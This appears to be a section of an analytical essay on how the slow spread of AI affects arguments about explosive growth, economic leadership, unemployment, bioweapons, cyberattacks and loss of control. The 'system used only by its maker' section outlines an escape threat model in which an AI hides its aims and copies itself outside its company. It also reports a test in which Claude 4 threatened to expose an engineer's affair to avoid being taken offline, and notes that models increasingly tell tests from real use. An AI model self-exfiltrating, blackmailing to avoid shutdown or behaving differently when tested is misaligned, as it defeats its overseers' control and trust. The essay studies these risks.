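In Erdil and Besiroglu's next model, growth can become explosive without new technology if AI workers are cheap enough. The equipment for an AI worker as productive as the average American must cost less than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output that people save. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. Their estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000, based on a middle estimate of how much computing the human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much, the cost would be $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced to raise the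 limit that high. They expect cheaper hardware to help, but they leave out the cost of robots.

Epoch AI, the research group where they worked, later built a more detailed model, *GATE* (2025). It calculates how much computing power a given investment buys, what share of the economy's tasks AI can do with it, and how much the economy then produces. It allows for some delay by making rapid investment expensive. For example, if building up capital at 10% a year adds 5% to the cost, building it up at 100% a year adds 50%.

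That limits how fast people build equipment, but it doesn't represent a hospital that has the equipment and still works the old way. GATE replaces the decisions of millions of firms with those of a single planner, who assigns computing power and workers to tasks to make people as well off as possible over time. Epoch AI also lists regulation that keeps AI out of certain occupations among the obstacles it may add later. On the other hand, the model leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields, which could make its forecasts too low.

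### The tasks that remain

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang object that an economy can grow only as fast as its hardest tasks allow. In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, they imagine an economy that produces only think pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast but does nothing for construction, the economy might only double in size, because more writing can't replace buildings. Similarly, if AI can summarise papers but people must still measure liquids into test tubes, the manual work will hold back new discoveries.

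Some of their evidence about AI's technical limits is from 2023 and is now outdated. Their evidence about adoption has held up better. Many London Underground trains still have human drivers, even though technology that could partly or wholly replace them has existed for decades. Housing, energy, transport and healthcare make up more than a third of American GDP, and all four are heavily regulated and involve a lot of physical work.

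Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula that allows a direct comparison with this objection. Suppose AI makes output in most tasks practically unlimited, and everyone moves to the remaining share of tasks, f. Total output then rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ describes how far more of one task can make up for less of another. The bottleneck gets worse as ρ falls further below zero.

| Share of tasks still done without AI | Increase in output if ρ = −1 | If ρ = −2 | If nothing can make up for a missing task |
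|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 16 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |

Ramani and Wang's example is in the top right of the table, and Erdil and Besiroglu emphasise the bottom left. Evidence on how easily machines replace workers suggests ρ is between −1.2 and −0.14, which favours larger increases. But nobody has measured ρ for an economy in which AI does most of the work.

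Adoption matters here because output depends on the share of tasks that people still do without AI, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu define f as the share that AI can't do cheaply. If AI could do 90% of tasks but firms used it for only half, output would rise 4-fold instead of 100-fold when ρ is −1.

The speed of adoption determines whether growth is explosive. A hundredfold rise in output means average growth of about 150% a year if it takes 5 years, 36% if it takes 15, and 17% if it takes 30. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that long delays are possible. But slow adoption could still end in a burst of growth. If AI took over 90% of tasks at an even pace over 30 years, output would only have tripled after 15 years, but would grow by more than 30% a year in the last four as the final bottlenecks disappeared. In practice, the last tasks would probably take longer to automate than the others, making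 such a burst less likely.

Sarma and colleagues report a large survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. This 69-year gap depends partly on the wording of the questions, which can move such answers by 10 to 15 years, but it is still much longer than most models of explosive growth allow.

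Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out machines and plans, and workers left illegally, until the government gave up in the 1840s. This is good evidence that a valuable technology is hard to suppress forever. But the bans lasted for decades, and a delay that long would be enough to make most predictions about AI wrong.

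### A delay in every round

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider research and production together in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, mainly because the amount of research AI can do is growing far faster than the number of human researchers. They accept that experiments and equipment could slow research, but expect abundant AI labour to get much more out of each experiment.

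They treat physical production as a separate process, an "industrial explosion". At first, AI can design things much faster than people can build them. But once robots can do most physical work, factories can produce robots that build more factories, and production no longer depends on the number of human workers.

Their claim about research could be true even if use lagged by decades, but the industrial explosion needs new equipment to start work quickly in every round. If robots take years to enter service, the output they would have produced in those years isn't available to pay for the next robots. In a simple model without depreciation, growth is

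g = g₀ · e^(−gd),

where g₀ is the growth rate with no delay, d is the delay in years, and both growth rates compound continuously. The last factor appears because today's new equipment comes from investment made d years ago, when the economy was smaller. The table gives the results as ordinary annual rates.

| Growth with no delay | With a 5-year delay | With a 15-year delay | With a 30-year delay |
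|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 8% | 5% |
| 100% | 25% | 13% | 8% |

Even an economy that would otherwise double every year falls short of explosive growth if each round of investment takes five years to come into use. Erdil and Besiroglu say that their result still holds with investment delays of a few years, with only a small loss of growth. That may be true for cheap AI workers in data centres, where growth without delays could be much higher than in this table, but it is harder to believe for mines and power stations.

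A delay that happens only once is much less harmful. If firms took 15 years to learn how to organise a factory run by robots, and could then put new robots to work as soon as they were built, explosive growth would start 15 years late but be just as fast. It therefore matters for these models whether people would have to reorganise once or repeatedly. If AI produces a century of new technology in a decade, they might have to reorganise almost constantly.

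### Does the best AI bring economic leadership?

Politicians and AI companies often describe AI as a race between countries, with the world's leading economy as the prize. The argument depends on four steps:

1. One country builds the best AI first.
2. Its AI then makes more discoveries than anyone else's.
3. Those discoveries raise that country's own output before they raise other countries'. (This step uses the assumption.)
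4. The country therefore comes to lead the world economy.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the countries that rose were those that spread general-purpose technologies most widely, and that inventing first has mattered less than people think. He attributes their success at this largely to "skill infrastructure", the schools, training and professional standards that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

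Ding's main evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. He argues that Britain's early lead owed more to the use of iron machinery in many trades than to its dominance in cotton. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. American firms had been better at spreading machine tools and standardised parts, helped by colleges that trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected its economy to overtake America's. It didn't, and Ding attributes this to the wider use of computers in the United States.

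Three cases can't exclude other explanations. The United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials, and Japan had a financial crash in the early 1990s. But the cases still count against the view that leading in research is enough, because Germany and Japan led in important new industries and gained less than expected.

An obvious reply is that AI, unlike dyes and memory chips, could speed up the research that produces its successors. A lead of a few months could then grow until slower diffusion no longer mattered. Amodei hopes democracies will gain a similar advantage. He proposes that a coalition of them get ahead in AI, deny adversaries the necessary chips, gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that join. He thinks even a temporary lead might become durable.

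A delay affects this argument mainly if its length differs between countries. If every country takes the same time to put discoveries to use, whether 5, 15 or 30 years, the country that leads in research still comes out ahead, only later. But if the leader takes 15 years and its rival takes 5, the leader must be more than ten years ahead in research for its economy to use better technology than its rival's.

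Now suppose these two countries start with the same knowledge, but AI makes research ten times as fast in the leading country only. For the first 15 years, the leader's economy still uses discoveries from before the acceleration, and its rival remains ten years ahead in the technology it uses. The leader overtakes its rival after about 16 years and then pulls away quickly, so a compounding lead in research can eventually outweigh a rival's better diffusion.

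This result also requires the rival not to learn what the leader has discovered. If each discovery leaks after three years, the rival can use it eight years after it was made, seven years before the leader does. The rival then stays ahead for as long as this continues, however fast the leader's research becomes. For a research lead to bring economic leadership, the leader must either keep its discoveries secret for a long time or be about as good at using them as its rivals. Restricting the rival's access to chips could help the leader, because a country needs chips to run AI throughout its economy as well as to do research. But the restrictions would do less to stop the rival from copying a new drug or battery.

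AI could strengthen a military faster than an economy, since one government can decide to buy a weapon. Amodei's plan relies partly on military strength, so slow diffusion would weaken it less than it would weaken a claim about the economy alone. But his offer to share AI's benefits would be worth little to other countries if they couldn't use them.

### Benefits that need few users

Some hopes don't need the assumption, because their value doesn't depend on building factories or on millions of people changing what they do. Amodei expects powerful AI to prove unsolved mathematical theorems, and a correct proof settles a question as soon as someone has checked it. Similarly, a proof that no method can solve a certain problem is valuable to the few people who would otherwise have spent years looking for one. Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and that may take them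 much longer than checking the proof.

Other benefits need only a few determined users. Amodei suggests that scientists could eliminate some diseases by altering the animals that carry them. They might release mosquitoes with a "gene drive", a genetic change that spreads through a wild population as the insects breed. Health workers wouldn't have to treat every patient or persuade them all to accept treatment. But a few governments would have to agree, and they might take years to decide because a release would be very hard to reverse.

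## Which fearful arguments about AI need quick use?

A few determined users can also be enough to do great harm, so the slow spread of AI protects people from some dangers but not others. Narayanan and Kapoor agree in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they give separate reasons for doubting two common fears. They don't expect AI to destroy huge numbers of jobs suddenly, because they expect firms to adopt it slowly. Their argument about misuse relies instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They don't count on slow adoption here, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company to cause harm.

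They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of jobs but thought AI dangerous enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release. Thompson's position is consistent, because someone who expects AI to take decades to change the economy can still believe that it will soon help a terrorist.

### Sudden mass unemployment

Amodei made the best-known forecast of job losses in May 2025. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. With one step that the article leaves implicit, the argument is:

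1. AI becomes able to do more and more office work as well as people do it.
2. Firms everywhere notice the savings at about the same time and replace their staff almost overnight. (This step uses the assumption.)
3. The people who lose their jobs can't find others quickly.
4. Unemployment therefore rises to 10 or 20%.

How much unemployment AI causes depends heavily on how quickly it displaces workers. Economists at Goldman Sachs think it could displace about 9% of workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Suppose each of them takes six months to find other work. If the losses are spread evenly over one year, AI will be keeping about 4.5% of workers unemployed by the middle of that year. If they are spread evenly over ten years, the figure never exceeds 0.45%, although just as many people lose their jobs. This assumes there is other work to find. If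 AI could do the new jobs too, slower use would only delay the rise in unemployment.

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs" (December 2026). A rate of 10% would mean about ten million more people out of work. Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still come true. He repeated the warning in January 2026, but Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in unemployment from AI.

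Companies also blame few layoffs on AI. Goldman counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in a typical month. The count includes only announced layoffs that the company attributed to AI, so it misses firms that stopped hiring or didn't replace people who left.

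It may also include layoffs that had other causes, because a manager may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that sales are weak. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. That 97% fall in five months can't reflect an equal fall in AI's ability to replace people, so these figures probably depend heavily on what companies choose to announce.

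### Fewer jobs for beginners

AI seems to have affected hiring more than layoffs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of several million Americans. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people therefore had 19% fewer jobs in the exposed occupations than if employment there had grown as fast as in the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 jobs in November 2022). In July 2025, the gap was 15%.

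Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Young people's employment fell behind mainly in work that relies on written, teachable knowledge, while employment grew faster for experienced people in work that relies on tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller one.

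*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) provides better evidence of cause. It follows 5,414 firms that already used GitHub, a service for managing computer code, when GitHub launched its AI assistant Copilot for businesses in January 2023. The firms reviewed their GitHub contracts on schedules set before Copilot existed. Buying Copilot was easiest during a review, so firms with early reviews tended to adopt it sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

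A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and it was hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers. The review had changed the decision of only about one firm in five, so the effect on those firms must have been much larger than 7.6%. Raymond and Dillon estimate it at 29%, or 39 new technical workers a quarter instead of 55. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. But these firms didn't lay off more people, and their total technical staff did not noticeably change in the first year. Other causes account for at least half of the general fall in technical hiring since 2022. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

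*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study by researchers at Denmark's central bank, found something similar in a whole country. By late 2025, firms that had adopted AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further below their previous employment path than other firms had. The whole gap came from less hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which employ too few people to affect national employment. A year earlier, *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) had described the effects in Denmark as negligible. Part of the difference may come from method, but the gap in the newer study also grew with time, from 6% after two years.

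Effects of this kind can occur even when diffusion is slow, and they are still harmful. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year, it can shrink by a tenth a year without dismissing anyone. Most of the harm then falls on people looking for their first job, who don't appear in a count of layoffs.

### Cutting jobs before AI can do them

One reply to the argument from slow diffusion is that firms can cut jobs because of AI before they use it well. A hiring freeze requires no software, training or new procedures. In 2025 Axios reported that executives were privately discussing whether to leave posts unfilled until they knew if AI could do the work better. Axios required its own managers to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before filling it.

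Many managers expect more from AI than they have gained from it so far. Tom's Hardware describes a survey by the consulting firm Mercer in which 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce their staff at least somewhat within two years, but only 32% of executives thought their organisations were good at combining people with AI. John Graham, who helps run a survey of American finance chiefs, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains executives see are more a wish than a fact. In the survey used for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), 63% of firms expected AI to make no difference to how many beginners they hire over the next two years, but 43% of large firms in information industries expected to hire fewer.

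A widespread belief that AI will soon be in use can lead firms to hire fewer young people, even if the belief is wrong. This could explain some of the fall in hiring, but probably not the fall that Raymond and Dillon measured, because the firms they compared had presumably read the same news about AI and differed mainly in when they could easily buy Copilot.

The expected cuts are also much smaller than those Amodei described. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 American finance executives how AI would change their staff numbers in 2026. Scaled up to the whole economy, the answers imply a loss of about 500,000 jobs, under 0.4% of the total, with a margin of error of about 240,000. Large firms expected to cut 0.7% of their staff, and small firms expected almost no change.

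Firms that cut jobs too early may also slow their own use of AI. A researcher compared layoff announcements with employees' reviews of their employers and wrote in Fortune (2026) that layoffs that firms justify by citing AI turn staff against it. Employees' attitudes to AI are one of the best predictors of whether it makes a firm more productive.

Slow adoption of AI is most likely to lead to sudden layoffs during a recession. Goldman's economists found that companies have usually waited for downturns to make the layoffs that automation allows. Suppose AI makes 9% of workers unnecessary over ten years, but firms keep them until a recession halfway through. Firms might then dismiss 4.5% of all workers within a year. If finding new work took a year, unemployment would rise by up to 4.5 percentage points on top of the recession's usual effect. Goldman expects little hiring and few layoffs in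 2027, and larger effects from AI later, according to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

Slow use therefore makes a sudden rise in unemployment to 10 or 20% much less likely, but it protects young people less, and this protection could fail in a recession.

### Dangerous knowledge in a few hands

The fear that AI will help someone make a biological weapon requires only one group of users. But it still assumes, for that group, that knowing how to make a weapon is closely followed by having one that works.

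Past attempts show how hard that can be. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, trained scientists and access to published research, and it spent years in the early 1990s trying to make biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, its attempts to spread disease made nobody ill. In 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo underground with a chemical weapon, far fewer than it had hoped. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for their 2011 report *Aum Shinrikyo* and concluded that a lack of hands-on experience was one reason for the cult's failures.

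Governments have had similar trouble. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Soviet factory struggled for years to reproduce a weapon that another Soviet site already made, although it had written instructions and experienced staff. She attributes many failures to secrecy, which kept specialists from discussing their work, and to fear of punishment, which led people to hide their mistakes. A terrorist group usually needs even more secrecy and has fewer specialists and less time. The Soviet programme did eventually produce weapons, so a lack of tacit knowledge protects better against small groups than against states.

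AI might supply some of what small groups lack. Unlike a written method, an AI system can answer questions, at any hour and without reporting the group to the police. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That doesn't show that the models would give such help, and a model that answers written questions well may still be a poor guide to practical laboratory work. A group would still need materials, equipment and people willing to take part.

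But AI could greatly increase the danger without removing every obstacle. Suppose an attack requires success at five steps, and a group has a one in three chance at each. It will succeed about once in 240 attempts. If AI raises the chance at two of the steps to 90% and does nothing for the other three, the group will succeed about once in 33 attempts, or about seven times as often.

The difficulty of putting knowledge into practice reduces these chances, but slow diffusion in the wider economy doesn't reduce any of them. Governments can add to that difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and closer tracking of dangerous substances, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

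Attacks on computers require much less of this practical knowledge. An attacker needs no laboratory and can often find out at once whether a method works. Clubic's "Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025" (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

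Although the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at 1.4%, the number has roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 of those found in 2025 to 1,400 of the 100,000 found in 2026. In this case use has grown about as fast as knowledge, as the assumption predicts. The number for 2026 may still rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws found in the autumn.

These figures don't show that attackers did twice as much damage, because some exploited flaws affect millions of computers and others very few. Recording a flaw also lets people fix it, and many people who use AI to look for flaws are trying to protect software.

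### A system used only by its maker

Some people fear that a company could lose control of an AI system before it has sold the system to anyone. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI company uses a new system to do much of its own research, with wide access to its code and computers.
2. The system has acquired aims that its makers didn't intend, and it conceals them.
3. Staff rely on the system so heavily that they fail to notice, or notice too late.
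4. The system copies itself to computers outside the company's control, or builds successors that share its aims.

None of these steps requires a customer. The argument does require the company that builds the system to use it promptly, but AI companies are among the quickest adopters of their own technology. Even if hospitals and banks took 50 years to use such a system, its makers could lose control of it in the first year. Charlotte Stix and colleagues examine AI companies' internal use of their systems in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and point out that governments and the public may know very little about it.

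The step about hidden aims is the most disputed. In 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude 4 model in an invented situation, with access to emails suggesting that it would soon be taken offline and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Axios reports that the model threatened to reveal the affair. This shows that a model can work against the people in charge of it, but the testers had designed the situation to put it under pressure. Tests can also make a system seem safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. Developers usually run these tests before a public release, and by then their own staff may have used the system for some time.

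Slow diffusion could still limit what happened next. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a system's capability and its power to affect the world. A system that escaped from its makers would need money, computers and people or machines to carry out its plans. If few factories, banks or armies depended on AI, it would have less to take over. This protection would be weaker if the system could persuade or pay people to help it, since they could do many things that machines were not yet in place to do.

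Slow use outside the company also has a disadvantage. When millions of people use a system, some of them find its faults, often where little is at stake. If only the company's staff use it, fewer people can notice its faults, and those who find a serious one may be under pressure to keep quiet.

### Losing influence slowly

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a danger that doesn't require a sudden event. They argue that institutions serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

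These changes could reinforce one another. A firm that profits from AI can use the money to lobby for laws that suit it, and a government that taxes such firms rather than workers has less to lose by agreeing. Competition makes it hard for anyone to stop, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose the ability to change course.

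This argument depends on deep use of AI, but not on quick use. Suppose people now earn 60% of all income by working, and that share eventually falls to 10%. The change takes 10 years if the share falls by five percentage points a year and 50 years if it falls by one, but the result is the same. But if most workers go on using AI for only an hour or two a week, institutions will still need them and the argument fails. It relies on the claim that people eventually use every technique they could profit from, and to a degree that no earlier technology reached.

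States that live on oil are a partial precedent. Many of their governments need little tax from ordinary people and allow them little say. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people's work. Norway is weaker evidence about AI, because it still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials.

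It is unclear whether slow use would reduce or increase this danger. A change that takes 50 years gives people time to write new rules and to decide who should own AI and share in its profits. But it also lets each generation get used to having slightly less influence than the last, without any single event to provoke resistance. In a quick change, people would be more likely to notice what they were losing but would have less time to act.

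### When protection comes later than the threat

Slow use makes AI more dangerous when attackers adopt harmful AI tools faster than the people at risk adopt protections. The difference between these two speeds then matters more than the average speed of diffusion.

Software flaws are the clearest current example. Anthropic publishes a list of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck, which was critical of the project, counted 217 flaws on the list marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers ("Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes," Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). Only about 4% were marked as fixed. The share should rise, since some reports were recent. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check each report and make sure a repair doesn't break something else.

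A repair also protects only those who install it. Suppose attackers and defenders learn of a flaw on the same day. Before AI, attackers need 30 days to exploit it, programmers need 60 days to write a repair, and a hospital takes another 90 days to install it. The table shows how long the hospital is exposed as AI speeds up different parts of this process.

| What AI changes | Attackers are ready | Repair is written | Hospital installs it | Days exposed |
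|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 150 | 120 |
| Everyone works twice as fast | Day 15 | Day 30 | Day 75 | 60 |
| Only attackers work faster (ten times) | Day 3 | Day 60 | Day 150 | 147 |
| Attackers and programmers work ten times as fast | Day 3 | Day 6 | Day 96 | 93 |
| Attackers work ten times as fast, and a flood of reports doubles the time to write a repair | Day 3 | Day 120 | Day 210 | 207 |

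If AI speeds up everyone equally, the hospital becomes safer. It can become safer even if its own habits don't change, as long as programmers speed up as much as attackers. The danger is greatest when AI finds flaws much faster than people can fix them, as in the last row.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful, because defenders have adapted to such tools before. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that automatically search for flaws on a scale no person could match. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the software being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the transition to the internet was rough, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI too.

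They doubt that AI will transform employment quickly, since organisations are slow to change. But the resilience they want society to build also depends on a great many organisations changing, including some of the slowest. If they are right about diffusion, resilience will come late. They partly accept this, and complain that the American government has done little to prepare. They still prefer resilience to restricting powerful models, because freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time. Even a few months could help, though, if defenders used them to repair the most important systems first.

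Some protection does spread quickly. A browser maker can send a repair to hundreds of millions of computers within days, without users having to do anything. Slow diffusion therefore affects defences least when a few companies can install them for everyone, and most when every hospital or town must buy them and learn to use them, or when someone must deliver them to each patient, as with vaccines.

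Law often changes even more slowly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before it passed. The Act came into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations to follow later. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it grows about fiftyfold in the 40 months between the proposal and the Act's coming into force, so a law written for one year's systems may fit later ones badly. Bengio and colleagues found that most measures to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary in early 2026, though 12 companies had published or updated safety plans in the previous year and a few governments had begun to make some practices compulsory.

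Laws written quickly can also be bad. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of an American bill would have made it a crime to publish any information on the internet about how to make bombs. The final version was much narrower. The government also restricted the export of encryption software, which later became essential to online banking and shopping, and eventually dropped most of those restrictions. Existing laws cover many harms that AI could cause. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot. Delay matters most where no existing law applies, such as when a company uses a dangerous system only internally and has no duty to tell anyone.
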